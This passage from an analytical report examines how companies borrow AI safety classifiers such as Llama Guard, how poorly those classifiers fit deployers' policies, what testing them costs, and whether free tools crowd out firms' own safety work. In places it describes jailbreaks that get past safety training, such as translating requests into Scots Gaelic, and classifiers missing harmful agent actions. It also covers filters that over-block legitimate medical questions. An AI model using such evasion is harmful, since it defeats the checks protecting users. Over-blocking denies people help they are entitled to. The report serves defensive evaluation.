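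The ledger would have one entry for the table-tennis retailer, which used GenTel-Shield without changes and returned test results that outside researchers had produced and published. This contribution is small, but other shops can use it, and a count of the retailer's own publications would miss it.

### What a proper study would sample

There seems to be no published survey of how many deployed products run a safety classifier. Such a survey should sample products that people use, because a list of model files leaves out most of the companies that matter.

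A study of reuse and return contributions would need separate samples of companies that only deploy models and small groups that train them. The first sample could come from business registers and app stores, and the second from accounts that have uploaded models. Large open-weight developers are few enough that the study could include them all.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chatbot has a filter, a random sample of about 385 companies gives a margin of error of no more than 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384).

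Sampling by popularity would be easier but would leave out most small developers. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to study the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Because many models appeared repeatedly, the sample contained 2,875 models, which accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads but 0.3 percent of the 851,000 models in the wider dataset.

When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from a classifier or from the chat model's own training, so researchers would have to look at how each product is set up. They should record which classifier the company runs, which messages it checks, what happens when it flags one, and whether anyone has tested it since installation. They should also ask what safety work the company did before adopting the tool, so that later surveys can show whether that work has shrunk.

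Companies without a classifier may be less willing to answer. Suppose 231 of the 385 companies reply, and 70 percent of those have a classifier. The share in the whole sample could be from 42 percent, if none of the others has one, to 82 percent, if they all do. Hosts could narrow this range by reporting how many of their customers use a classifier, without naming them.

The labs that publish the tools could also help measure reuse. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* breaks down downloads by model for organisations on paid plans, and some can also get logs of individual requests. Meta could use such logs to estimate how many separate organisations download Llama Guard, which would be far more useful than the number of requests.

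To measure return contributions, the study should ask both borrowers and publishers, because a company may report a serious flaw privately. Estimating the hours of work behind each contribution would also be better than counting contributions, because a count would give fixing a typo in Qwen3Guard's instructions the same weight as spending three months labelling test messages in a language the classifier handles badly.

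## When a borrowed tool does not fit

A safety classifier's published error rates depend on its developer's rules and test data. A company that borrows the classifier may have quite different rules and messages, so even a complete survey of which companies run it would not show how well it works for them.

### Llama Guard 4's error rates

Hugging Face (2025) published Meta's results for Llama Guard 4 on the day of its release. In English, the classifier caught 69 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 percent of harmless ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43 percent of harmful answers on average and wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless ones.

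Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful:

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 69 | 43 |
| Harmful answers missed | 31 | 57 |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 1,089 | 297 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 13% |

A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each flagged English answer would need almost ten hours to find the 69 harmful ones. If the company blocked flagged answers automatically, it would withhold about 16 harmless answers for every harmful one.

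Most of the flags are wrong because harmful answers are rare in this example. If 1,000 of the 10,000 answers were harmful, about 41 percent of the English flags would be right. The English F1 of 61 percent implies that roughly half the flags in Meta's test were right, so the test evidently contained a large share of harmful answers.

The figures may also hide large differences between hazards. They are averages over 13 equally weighted hazards, according to Meta's description of the model, which NVIDIA hosts. A company whose users mostly send hate speech could see very different results.

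### The deployer's own rules

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* includes a rule against any specialised financial, medical or legal advice. A pharmacy's chatbot would break this rule by correctly telling a customer how many tablets to take. Flagging that answer would be correct under Meta's rule but a false alarm for the pharmacy.

The pharmacy could switch the category off, but the classifier could then also miss harmful requests in that category. In Hugging Face's demonstration, Llama Guard 4 classifies a question about how to make a bomb as unsafe, then as safe once the user has switched off three categories. Rewriting a category is more precise, provided the classifier follows the new wording. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test a classifier under one fixed policy, so its scores don't show whether it would follow a different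 one. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this for images by changing the policy so that the correct verdict on the same image changes too.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well classifiers handle rules they were not built for. They used a language model to extract safety rules from 17 regulations and official policy documents covering 13 jurisdictions. They then used other models to help write and label test examples in 13 language settings. The scores below are F1, where 1 is perfect.

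| Classifier | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| BabelGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Llama Guard 4 caught only 3 percent of the harmful answers. The comparison is uneven because the researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard the relevant rule with each message, and had also trained BabelGuard on 31,000 examples from the same project. But gpt-oss-safeguard came fairly close to BabelGuard without that training, which suggests that a developer with a well-written policy can get much of the benefit without training anything. The developer would still have to watch for false alarms, since gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 27 percent of the harmless plain requests.

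### Language and culture

Singlish, the everyday speech of Singapore, mixes English with local slang and words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *LionGuard* (2024), which describes a classifier built for Singlish, reports that Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective all missed a hateful comment containing a local slur. But the LionGuard classifier missed a comment calling permanent residents leeches, which Llama Guard and OpenAI's service caught.

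GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has since replaced that classifier. The new version, *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), uses an OpenAI model to turn each message into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A tiny network with 0.85 million parameters then scores the embedding for six kinds of harm and for overall safety.

The team trained this network on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. To save on labelling, it compared six language models with six human labellers, then used the three models that agreed best with the humans to label all the texts. On a Singlish benchmark, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1 percent, compared with 60.6 percent for Llama Guard 4.

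Local data made most of the difference. With the same design, training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3 percent, while training on public English datasets alone gave 45.3. Combining them raised the score only to 81.5. In an early trial, the team fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on local data, and it scored 4 points higher on Singlish than the embedding design. But the fine-tuning took 16 hours on a powerful graphics processor, while the embedding design took about a minute to train without one.

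LionGuard 2 did only moderately well on Tamil, and it scored 70.5 percent on OpenAI's English moderation benchmark, well behind Llama Guard 3's 82.2 percent. It still depends on a frontier lab, because GovTech would have to retrain and retest it if OpenAI changed the embedding model.

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, 1.47 million of them machine-translated from an English dataset. On their own test, it had an F1 of 87 percent for harmful requests, compared with 68 percent for Llama Guard 3. On the non-English part of XSafety, an outside benchmark, it scored only about 35 percent, though Llama Guard 3 scored even lower.

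PolyGuard may have inherited some of its competitor's blind spots, because Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o supplied many of its training labels. It also relies on machine translation, as *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish benchmark, points out, and this may be another weakness. Tan and colleagues found that adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to their training data lowered the scores. They suspect that the translating model had made the comments less toxic or got their meaning wrong.

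Translating users' messages before classifying them may work better than using a multilingual classifier. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that it does for most languages with little training data. A developer could try this first with little effort, although the translation could lose slang.

Safety tools can leave large gaps in protection in some languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on requests to write misinformation. The tool flagged fewer than 10 percent of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language, and often 30 to 50 percent of those in other languages. Meta's categories cover only some kinds of misinformation, which may explain why the rates were low in every language but does not explain the difference between languages.

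### Changes to the guarded model

A company can lose protection by changing its chat model, even if it keeps the same classifier and customers. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 1,100 dangerous medical requests. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent of them. UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine, did so for 61.2 percent, while another medical version did so for 4.8 percent.

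If a filter caught 69 percent of unsafe answers from either model, about 5 unsafe answers would get past it for every 1,000 dangerous requests to the original model, compared with about 190 for UltraMedical. A company that monitored only the filter's catch rate would not notice the difference, because the rate would be the same for both models.

Safety classifiers may not have been trained on text from chat models that write out their reasoning. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports an F1 of 59.3 percent for Llama Guard 4 on output from such models. Llama Guard 3 scored 72.0 percent on the same test, so a company that upgraded to the newer version could have ended up with a worse filter for this kind of output.

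The mismatch is greatest when the model acts through tools. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes everything on a computer. Llama Guard assesses the command by the text around it, without accounting for the fact that the deletion can't be undone. Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless, such as reading a settings file, copying a password from it and sending a message.

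Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, recorded an agent called OpenClaw using a computer while controlled by each of four models. Llama Guard 3 caught 0.5 to 7 percent of the harmful runs. The researchers then collected known threats from published research, turned them into computer tasks and had OpenClaw attempt them. They labelled each run as a whole and trained Llama Guard on the results. The retrained version caught 83 to 93 percent of the harmful runs.

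Judging by the published scores, the retrained classifier also flagged between 17 and 47 percent of the harmless runs, depending on which model controlled the agent. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a judge without retraining, caught 83 to 88 percent of the harmful runs but flagged at least half of the harmless ones. These false-alarm rates are rough because the test had few harmless runs, but they are high enough that a company could hardly let either classifier stop an agent automatically.

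Another problem with judging a complete run is that the harm may already have happened. *ToolSafe* (2026) therefore checks each tool call separately, which gives software a chance to stop a dangerous one.

### Children, patients and players

*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on conversations between young people and chatbots. The risks included grooming, manipulation and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Llama Guard 3 caught 8.1 percent of the risky exchanges under its own policy and 8.3 percent when the researchers replaced its categories with ones written for young people. The same change raised the catch rate of another classifier, Aegis, from 45 to 66 percent.

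The researchers then fine-tuned Aegis, which another team had built from Llama Guard, on about 9,500 exchanges. The resulting model, also called YouthSafe, caught 89 percent, and 88 percent of its flags were right. It would probably do worse in real use, because language models wrote most of the test conversations by the same process that produced much of the training data. *SaplingGuard* (2026) adds that most classifiers examine only the latest prompt and answer, though the risk may depend on who the user is and what was said earlier. For example, "You only need me" might be harmless in an adult's romance story but worrying in a companion chatbot's message to a lonely 13-year-old.

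In medicine, the main problem may be that safety tools block too much. In tests by Li and colleagues, the smallest Llama Guard 3 model blocked 98.6 percent of the dangerous requests, but also 7.4 percent of 1,000 ordinary clinical questions. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 0.2 percent of the clinical questions, but caught only 46 percent of the dangerous requests.

Adding Llama Guard to Llama 3.1 lowered the share of unsafe answers from 1.6 to 0.1 percent, but it also reduced a score for safe and useful guidance, such as directing someone to a doctor, from 96.2 to 1.3 percent. Llama 3.1 already handled nearly all the dangerous requests well. The filter mostly replaced its careful answers with a block, which could leave someone asking about an overdose worse off.

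Evidence on games is thinner. Llama Guard could mistake a fantasy game player's plot to murder a king for help with a violent crime, and it might miss bullying between players in game slang. Social media is the closest domain that has been measured. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to PolyGuard, compared 19 classifiers in eight domains and found that each was strong in some and weak in others. Classifiers that did well on private messages usually also did well on community posts and live streaming. A game studio might therefore do better to start with a classifier that performs well on social media than with the one with the best overall average.

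### Why benchmark scores mislead

The benchmark scores a deployer would use to compare classifiers partly measure how closely each classifier's policy matches the one behind the test. Meta left competitors out of its results for Llama Guard 4 because they follow different policies. Researchers who compare classifiers often have to simplify the labels first. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, converts all verdicts to safe or unsafe, which can make a disagreement about policy look like an error.

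The safety classifier Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose mode, and comparing them shows how much policy matters. On the Aegis benchmark, the largest version scored 91.4 percent in strict mode and 76.0 percent in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it scored 68.8 percent in strict mode and 81.3 percent in loose mode. The classifier was the same each time, but the two benchmarks have different definitions of unsafe content.

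The Qwen team calculated its headline average of 90.0 percent on English prompts by using the better-scoring mode on each benchmark. Either mode alone would have averaged about 86 percent, slightly below the 87.0 the team reported for PolyGuard. A deployer can choose the mode that suits its policy, but it would need its own labelled messages to know which one that is.

Some tests contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score. LionGuard 2 scored 100 percent on one of these, SimpleSafetyTests, but that score doesn't measure how often it flags harmless prompts.

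A classifier may also have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on public prompts to 33.8 percent on newly written ones. The new prompts also disguised their purpose in unfamiliar ways, so they may simply have been harder. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one detector's F1 fell from a perfect 1.0 on a test that overlapped with public data to zero on unseen attacks.

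One good score can be weak evidence that a safety tool works. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model caught nearly all the dangerous medical requests, but in tests by Zhao and colleagues it flagged about 46 percent of harmful requests and about the same share of harmless ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

### How to test the fit

The pharmacy could learn much more from its own messages. It would start by writing down what its chatbot may and may not do, with examples of borderline cases. A random sample of 1,000 recent exchanges would then show how often the classifier raises false alarms. But if 1 percent of exchanges are harmful, the sample would contain only about ten harmful ones, too few to measure how often the classifier misses them. The pharmacy would also collect about 200 harmful examples from complaints, staff attempts to provoke bad answers, and exchanges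 flagged by an existing filter.

With 200 harmful examples, a measured catch rate of 69 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 points. An 11 percent false-alarm rate measured on the random sample would have a margin of about 2 points. These margins don't account for bias in how the examples were collected. If most of the harmful examples came from an old filter, for instance, the test would underrepresent the harmful content that filter missed.

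At least two people, one of them a pharmacist, would label the exchanges without seeing the classifier's output. Yu and colleagues saved time by having their three annotators first label the same 15 percent of the real conversations, compare answers and clarify the rules, and then divide up the rest.

The pharmacy would next set the threshold for blocking an answer, using half of the labelled exchanges and keeping the other half for a final check. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed harmful answer is compared with a false alarm. For example, suppose Llama Guard 4's two pairs of error rates came from two thresholds on one classifier. The lower threshold would catch 26 more harmful answers in 10,000 and raise 792 more false alarms. It would be worth choosing only if one missed answer did more harm than about 30 false alarms. This might be true for advice about overdoses but not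 for mild swearing.

The pharmacy would then read the errors and rewrite the parts of the policy that the classifier had misapplied. For example, it could replace Meta's ban on medical advice with a ban on doses above those in the official leaflet. If rewriting the policy had as little effect as it did on Llama Guard 3 in the youth tests, the pharmacy would need a different classifier or some fine-tuning. It would run the final check on the reserved exchanges only after making these changes, because repeatedly adjusting the policy to fit those exchanges would make the results look better than they are.

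The pharmacy needs to repeat the test whenever it fine-tunes or replaces its chat model, gives the model a new tool, adds a language or changes the classifier. It can reuse the old customer questions, but a new chat model will answer them differently, so people will have to label the new answers.

### What the test costs

For one language and one product, the work might look roughly like this:

| Task | Hours |
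|---|---|
| Writing the rules | 10 |
| Collecting exchanges and removing personal details | 12 |
| Two people labelling 1,200 exchanges at a minute each | 40 |
| Settling disagreements | 6 |
| Running the classifier and setting the threshold | 12 |
| Reading errors, rewriting the policy and checking again | 16 |
| Total | 96 |

These guesses add up to about two and a half weeks of full-time work. Labelling only a shared 15 percent of the exchanges twice, as in the youth study, would save about 17 hours. Each extra language would add perhaps 60 hours of collecting and labelling, and would require someone who speaks it well. By contrast, running 1,200 exchanges through Llama Guard 3 once would cost about 30 cents at Cloudflare's prices.

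Upgrades can also require software work. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, its library for running classifiers supports Llama Guard 3 but deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4, which needs extra image-processing software. A company using that library could not upgrade just by changing a setting.

A free classifier still saves the pharmacy far more than 96 hours, since it would otherwise have to train its own. But a small firm may not be able to spare an employee for two weeks, and nothing requires it to test the classifier before switching it on. A firm that runs the test also does part of the work of making the tool useful, even if it never publishes anything.

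A hundred pharmacies testing separately would spend about 9,600 hours, much of it on the same questions. Publishing one good set of labelled exchanges would save most of the others a lot of labelling, but developers might then train classifiers on it, making it less useful as a test. A trade association could avoid this by keeping the set private and testing new classifiers for its members.

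## Does borrowing replace a developer's own safety work?

A borrowed safety tool can lead a developer to do more safety work of its own, or less. One pharmacy might spend two weeks testing and adjusting a free classifier, which it would not have done without the tool. Another might install the same classifier and cancel the tests it had planned. When a developer cuts its own safety work because a borrowed tool is available, this is called crowding out. Economic theory allows for both responses, and there is little direct evidence on which is more common.

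### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a level of safety s is worth 6·ln(1 + s) to a developer. The developer chooses its own effort e, which costs 1 per unit, and gets a borrowed tool of quality t for free.

If the tool and the effort are substitutes, safety is their sum, s = e + t. Another unit of effort is worth 6/(1 + e + t), and the developer keeps working until this falls to 1, at e = 5 − t. It puts in 5 units of effort without a tool and 2 with a tool worth 3, so safety is 5 in both cases. The tool saves the developer 3 units of work but makes its customers no safer. They would be safer only if the tool were worth more than 5, the level of safety the developer would reach alone.

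If a developer's own effort (e) and the borrowed tool's quality (t) are complements, each makes the other more useful. Safety can then be modeled as s = e × t, and the developer now chooses e = 6 − 1/t. With a poor tool worth 0.5, it puts in 4 units of effort and gets a safety level of 2. Improving the tool to 3 raises its effort to about 5.7 and safety to 17.

The same classifier can add to a developer's own safety work or replace some of it. OctoAI used Llama Guard to search for requests that other filters had missed, which gave its own staff more to work on. Another company could instead install it to replace a human moderator. Training recipes are harder to use as a substitute because the developer still has to do the training.

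### Crowding out in charity

Economists have studied the substitutes case mostly through charity and taxes. Suppose a donor gives $100 a year to a lifeboat service, and the government then taxes the donor $30 and gives the money to the service. A donor who cares only about the service's total income and their own remaining money will cut the gift to $70, leaving both amounts unchanged. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analysed how far government provision crowds out private contributions in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Andreoni and Kanbur's *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (2007) lists complete crowding out, under fixed taxes on people who already give, among the 1986 paper's startling results.

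A free safety tool does not meet the conditions for that result, because borrowers of Llama Guard pay no tax to fund it and so end up better off. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) set out the model in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. Each contributor chooses the total it wants based on its own income plus what others provide. If a developer puts a tenth of any extra resources into safety, a free tool worth 3 units will raise its safety by 0.3 units and cut its own effort by 2.7. Crowding out was complete in the worked example only because the developer did not want more safety when it had more money.

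Faias and colleagues also stress that shifting income between people leaves the total unchanged only if all of them contribute both before and after the shift. This condition matters here because many small firms do no safety work to begin with.

Crowding out is also weaker in experiments than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni found that crowding out was incomplete and that participants who paid a tax towards the shared good were significantly more cooperative. He took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing. A company is unlikely to enjoy giving as a person does, but it may keep its own safety staff because they reassure customers.

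### Research needed to use other people's research

Economists have made the complements case for corporate research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly to be able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. They showed that such spillovers may encourage an industry to invest more in research, because a firm with no researchers of its own cannot make much use of what others discover. The usual view was that firms would invest less if rivals could learn from their research. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe the effect Cohen and Levinthal identified as making firms' research efforts complementary.

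The evidence for this is suggestive. In a follow-up, *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal compared American companies' research spending across industries and found that spillovers had a positive effect in two industry groups. They cautioned that this was not a direct test of their model.

Their argument also depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to use. A developer needs skilled staff to adapt OpenAI's tamper test, but hardly any to send messages to Llama Guard through Cloudflare. Making a safety tool easier to install should therefore lead more developers to use it but give each one less reason to build expertise.

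### A generalist and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that both invest in the safety of one product. A generalist builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces minimum safety levels for one company, both or neither.
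2. The companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist sees that level and can raise it further.

Either company can walk away, which leaves both with nothing. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split revenue equally and there is no regulation, the specialist and the generalist each add 0.25, beyond which more safety would cost them more than it earned. Safety therefore reaches 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

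The specialist adds 0.25 however safe the generalist's model is, so borrowing does not crowd out the specialist's own safety work here. But this result assumes that revenue rises steadily with safety and that the specialist's cost depends only on what it adds. If extra safety became less valuable as the product got safer, as in the earlier example, the specialist would do less work on a safer model.

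A legal minimum can make the product slightly less safe than it would be with no rule at all. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the level the companies were reaching anyway. The specialist now has to make up whatever the generalist leaves undone, so the generalist adds nothing and the specialist does all the work. With an equal split, the generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist makes only about 0.005.

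Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari call this backfiring. They prove that, in this version of the game, however the companies split the revenue, some weak minimum will cause backfiring as long as both get a share. They also solved nearly 50,000 games in which the companies chose performance as well as safety, and found backfiring there too. Regulating both companies worked better. With minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety reaches 1 and each company makes 0.25. The companies could not have reached this outcome just by promising to, because the specialist moves last and would gain by adding less safety than it had agreed to.

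If the model holds for borrowed tools, they are most likely to crowd out a developer's own safety work when the developer is aiming for a fixed standard. A company that only needs its chatbot to pass an audit can cut its own work by as much as a better classifier contributes. In the backfiring case, though, the large company relies on the small one, the opposite of what one would expect from Olson's argument.

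Fine-tuning can make a specialist's product less safe than the model it started with, as it did with UltraMedical. The assumption that this cannot happen is clearly too generous to the specialist.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found no backfiring in a model with one provider and several competing firms. The provider invests in safety first. The firms then negotiate their access fees, add safety data of their own and compete for customers. The provider's data and a firm's data add up, so they are substitutes, but each of the firm's examples counts for more because it fits the firm's task better. In one possible setting of the model, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth about 100 of the firm's, so a firm that wanted the equivalent of 500 of its own examples would still collect 400.

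Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the provider may invest too little because its fees do not capture the full benefit. The model covers everyday failures such as unqualified legal advice, not catastrophic risks. It suggests that even when a borrowed tool is a substitute for a firm's own safety work, the firm may keep doing that work if the tool is a poor fit and mistakes would drive customers away.

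### Entrants under less scrutiny

Small developers may also do little safety work for reasons unrelated to borrowing. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a new one that wants to enter its market. Each company decides what share of its training examples to label for performance and what share for safety, then fits a simple statistical model to them. The two goals partly conflict, so labelling for safety somewhat reduces performance. The established company has to meet a stricter safety standard because regulators and the public watch it more closely.

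Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how many examples the entrant needs to match the established company's performance. If the entrant faces no safety standard, the number is finite even when its rival has unlimited data, because no amount of data restores all the performance the rival loses through safety training.

When the rival's data are limited, the entrant at first needs about as many examples as the rival. As the rival's dataset grows beyond a certain point, the entrant's requirement grows more slowly. At a rate based on research on language models, the entrant needs about eight times as many examples when the rival's data increase 16-fold. Eventually, more data for the rival doesn't raise the entrant's requirement.

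An entrant that has to meet a safety standard needs more data as that standard gets closer to the incumbent's. Each time the performance advantage from its laxer standard halves, the entrant needs about eight times as much data at first, and later about fifteen times as much.

Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that new companies' use of this advantage leads to a race to the bottom on safety. Their analysis is very simplified. It assumes that all users choose the best-performing AI model, and it doesn't address whether the new company survives after entering the market. But in their analysis, the new company does less safety work than its rival even though there are no safety tools to borrow. Comparing Anthropic's safety work with a small competitor's therefore can't show that free tools crowded out the competitor's own efforts.

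### What developers report

Surveys give some idea of how much safety work developers do that borrowed tools could replace. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on ready-made models and surveyed 86. Most knew a good deal about how AI can fail, but what they did about it was often inadequate, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. They relied on outside parties and resources, but also monitored their systems and added technical safeguards. Their main difficulty was a lack of guidance from policies and regulations, so some might do more if they had clearer instructions.

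Product managers seem to do even less testing. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports a survey in which about 80 percent of them had adopted at least one responsible-AI practice, most often something easy, such as taking a training course (42.6 percent). Only 14.2 percent reported red teaming or similar adversarial testing. A free classifier can't have replaced much red teaming among the others unless they used to do it and stopped before the survey.

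The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations, surveyed its members about 2024 and received 110 responses. Spisak, Greco and colleagues reported that respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10 and learned about it mainly from internal teams and NIST, the American standards agency. Borrowing had evidently not eliminated in-house expertise in this group, although about half the respondents worked for large enterprises. Legal concerns motivated respondents most, followed by regulation and then customer satisfaction. If many of them aim only to comply with the law, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model would predict a good deal of crowding out.

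Interviews about AI coding assistants provide some evidence that people become less careful when a tool takes over part of their work. One of the 15 developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said, "I used to think through edge cases more." Another assumed that the assistant knew more about security than they did. But some reported no change in their habits, and others carefully inspected the assistant's code. These findings may not apply to safety classifiers, and they depend on developers' memories of how careful they used to be.

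Model cards provide little evidence either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that the safety wording in a card depends mainly on who developed the model, and that a model's popularity explains less than 1 percent of the variation in documentation detail. A drop in safety wording after a tool's release might therefore only mean that different developers were publishing models. Readers also can't tell from a card whether a model's safe behaviour comes from its developer or from the model it was built on.

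There seems to be no causal study of whether the release of a safety tool changes developers' own safety work. The surveys each describe a single period, so they cannot show what the same developers would have done without the tool.

### A study around the release of Llama Guard

Researchers could still run such a study, because many old open-weight models remain available to download. The first Llama Guard, released in December 2023, covered only English. If its release led developers to neglect the safety of their chat models, new models for English speakers should have become less safe relative to new models for speakers of other languages.

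The sample would be chat models that small groups fine-tuned from Llama 2 in the four months before and the four months after the release. The dataset behind *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* lists models' parents, languages and creation dates. The dates are accurate from March 2022 onward. Researchers would give each model the same harmful prompts, translated where necessary, with no filter installed. They would compare each model's refusal rate with that of the Llama 2 model it came from, to separate the developer's own safety work from safety inherited from the parent.

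Suppose the English models' refusal rate fell from 60 to 58 percent while the other models' rate rose from 50 to 56 percent. If the English models' rate would otherwise have risen by 6 points too, the release left it 8 points lower than it would have been. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of about 30 points across models, the study would need about 440 models in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. Finding enough models for the comparison group might be hard, since over three quarters of the models that list any language list English.

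Several things could make the result misleading:

- **Other events.** EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act within two days of Llama Guard's release. This may have led developers working in other European languages to take more care, which would look like crowding out among the English models. Researchers could check whether the result holds without those languages.
- **Different trends.** Some people fine-tune models specifically to remove refusals, and they may do this mostly in English. The study should exclude these models and check that refusal rates in the two groups were moving in parallel before December 2023.
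- **Access to other tools.** Developers could translate messages into English and use Llama Guard anyway, and those working in English already had OpenAI's moderation service. Both would make the effect look smaller than it was.
- **Missing models.** Developers may have deleted their worst models, and the dataset includes only those that were still public when the researchers collected it.

Developers that installed Llama Guard probably cared more about safety to begin with than those that did not, so a simple comparison of the two groups could be misleading.

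This study would leave out companies that only deploy models. To cover them, a lab releasing a new classifier could offer free installation help to a random half of 440 small firms and make the others wait six months for it. Researchers would record each firm's hours of safety work and have outsiders attack its chatbot. They would need both measures because a firm that works fewer hours may still have a safer product.

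### Borrowers who would have done nothing

Defenders of borrowing can reply that many small firms had no safety work to displace. In the worked example, suppose safety is worth only 0.8·ln(1 + s) to a firm. The first unit of effort is then worth 0.8 but costs 1, so the firm does no safety work. A tool that adds 3 raises its safety from 0 to 3 without displacing anything. If the tool instead complements the firm's own work, the firm starts to put in about 0.47 units of effort.

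The reply is convincing for companies like the table-tennis retailer. It also fits the view in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that making safety measures easier to adopt can be a powerful way to spread them, alongside regulation.

Total effort can therefore fall while safety improves. For example, nine firms might do nothing on their own while a careful tenth firm puts in 5 units of effort. If all ten get an additive tool worth 3 units, the careful firm can cut its effort to 2 and stay as safe as before. Total effort then falls from 5 to 2, but average safety rises from 0.5 to 3.2. The improvement is much smaller if most people use the careful firm's product. If it has 90 percent of the users, the average user's safety rises only from 4.5 to 4.8.

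Without a free filter, a firm that does no safety work of its own might have used AI less. If having the filter leads the firm to open its chatbot to many more people, total harm can rise even though each conversation is safer. For example, a filter that catches 69 percent of harmful answers lets 31 percent through. If the firm then handles four times as many conversations of the same kind, 24 percent more harmful answers reach users than before. More people would also get useful answers, so the expansion might still be worthwhile.

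The reply does not apply to large open-weight developers, which can afford their own safety work. Alibaba and Mistral built their own classifiers even though Llama Guard was already freely available, though both might have done more with nothing to borrow. There seems to be no documented case of a well-funded developer dropping its own red team because of a free classifier, but a company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

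## Tools that flow from universities and open-source groups to frontier labs

Frontier labs, too, have used safety tests, datasets and training methods from university researchers, non-profits and a government institute, most of them with far less money than the labs.

### StrongREJECT at OpenAI

In February 2024, researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and elsewhere published StrongREJECT, a test of how well a model resists jailbreaks. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier automated tests overstated how effective jailbreaks were. Some counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. For example, earlier research had reported that translating a request for bomb-making instructions into Scots Gaelic got it past GPT-4's safety training. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack three times and got full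 answers, but the advice was useless, such as making sure the workplace was clean.

StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests and an automatic grader. A refusal scores 0. The grader rates any other answer from 1 to 5 on how convincing it is and from 1 to 5 on how specific it is, then converts the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Ratings of 4 and 2, for example, give a score of 0.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names its jailbreak test after StrongREJECT and cites the paper. OpenAI added known jailbreaks to its own harmful requests and graded the answers with its own graders, so it seems to have borrowed the approach more than the prompts or the grader. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 99.5 to 99.9 percent of the time, depending on the type of request. The older o3 had already scored at least 98.5 percent, which left little room to measure improvement.

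By March 2026, OpenAI had replaced StrongREJECT with a harder test based on red-teaming exercises, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers over several messages (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). The new test appears to be private. Outsiders still use StrongREJECT, and *A Safety Report*, an academic paper that used it, found that most of the 2026 models it tested do well on refusal tests of this kind. Thinking Machines had the same problem with high scores when it tested Inkling.

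OpenAI cited the researchers, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists most of them by name. One of them, Olivia Watkins, later co-wrote OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss.

### Inspect and Claude

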